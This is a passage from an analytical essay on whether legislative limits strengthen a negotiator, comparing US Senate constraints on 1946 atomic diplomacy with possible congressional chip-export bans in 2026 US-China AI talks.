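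There is little sign that he tried. When he asked the other ministers to add the clause about working in stages, he justified it by citing the November declaration. Truman gave Vandenberg his public assurance only after the ministers had published their agreement. A limit that appears after a deal cannot improve its terms, and may only make the other side wonder what else will change.

In June 1946, Baruch told the United Nations that further disclosures of atomic information would depend on ratification, but this gained him nothing. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons before verification, and the United States wanted working controls before giving up its bombs. It is fairly safe to infer that the two positions would not have overlapped even if the Senate had approved whatever Truman sent it.

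Moscow probably did not see the Senate as a separate obstacle. In September 1946 Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, reported to Molotov that leading figures in both American parties supported the same foreign policy. He described Vandenberg as a leader of a reactionary bloc in Congress. Molotov had asked for the report, so it may partly reflect what he wanted to hear. But if the Soviet government shared this view, it would probably have taken an American plea about the Senate as an excuse.

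At first, American officials also made little use of Congress in their arguments with the British. In early 1946 they relied mainly on the United Nations Charter and the wording of the November memorandum. They had earlier chosen to negotiate an executive agreement, which needed no Senate vote, so they could not easily have claimed that the Senate was an obstacle.

This changed in August 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave American negotiators almost exactly the kind of limit Schelling describes, a public law that the president could not change alone. In the talks of 1947–1948 they obtained most of the uranium ore and gave Britain no plant designs. The Act may have helped by making it pointless for Britain to hold out for the designs. This is also an inference, and the outcome has other explanations. Lovett believed that the British gave way on the ore because they feared for Western security.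 Britain also badly needed American aid.

The Senate probably strengthened American negotiators very little before the Act, mainly because the administration already agreed with it on what mattered most. Clark and colleagues point out that a domestic veto constrains a negotiator only if it is stricter than the negotiator's own limit. The Senate's limit on sharing industrial know-how was no stricter than the administration's. In the example, a president whose own limit was 40 would be pointing to a senator with the same limit.

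### Could Trump use Congress as leverage with China?

While the chip bills are pending, Trump could tell Xi to accept a modest deal now because Congress is about to rule out anything better. Putnam mentions a similar tactic, in which a negotiator warns that the alternative to dealing with him is worse. If a ban became law, Trump could say he had no power to sell Blackwell-class chips.

There is no clear public evidence that American officials have used either argument with Beijing. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI earlier in the year and signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), which does not trace this to Congress. In November, as Congress moved towards tighter chip controls, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the curbs, "We just need them enforced", according to *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). He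 sounds more like he is defending the administration's own restrictions than blaming Congress for them. Officials may speak differently in private.

Whether Beijing would believe such an argument can only be inferred. It has some reason to take the bills seriously, and it protested them in July. But in 2025 it saw congressional negotiators drop the GAIN AI Act after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Trump's party controls both houses, so Chinese officials might suspect that he could stop a chip bill if he wanted to. They could also hope that Nvidia would get the limits loosened for them. Putnam calls such groups "silent allies" at the opponent's domestic table.

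How much the law helped a U.S. negotiator would depend heavily on its form. If Congress could block licences only by joint resolution, Trump could veto the resolution, and 34 senators would be enough to sustain the veto. Chinese negotiators would know this, so they would have little reason to believe that Congress was stopping him from allowing a sale. A flat ban would be much more convincing, but it would also remove the best chips from the negotiation, and China could wait for an 18-month ban to expire.

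A ban might therefore have the same effect as the senator who accepts at most 25. If China would limit its training of large models only in return for Blackwell chips, the ban would make an agreement impossible.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes two directions for American controls, a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely. On that path, Trump might keep H200-class chips to trade while Congress ruled out anything better. This looks more like the senator who accepts up to 40. Congress's limit would help Trump only if China's minimum were low enough, and China's reluctance to accept H200s suggests that it may not be. MacCarthy's *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026) argues that Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems at all, because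 the United States could exploit that dependence at any time. If so, they would lose little by refusing the chips, and threatening to withhold them would give Trump little leverage.

Congress is an even less convincing excuse for refusing to discuss safety. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) shows that some members were pressing for talks in September. In mid-November MacCarthy expected Congress and regulators to tighten chip controls without stopping the safety dialogue. Trump could still plausibly tell Xi that Congress would object to sharing technical details of American models, though no senator has yet had to vote on that.

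A law would give a president more leverage if it lifted the ban once China had met stated conditions. Chinese negotiators would then know what they had to do and what they would get, much as Schmidt did with Carter. Congress put a condition into the 1946 Act but reserved the right to decide whether international safeguards were effective. Truman therefore could not have promised the Soviet Union that accepting inspectors would be enough to get industrial information.
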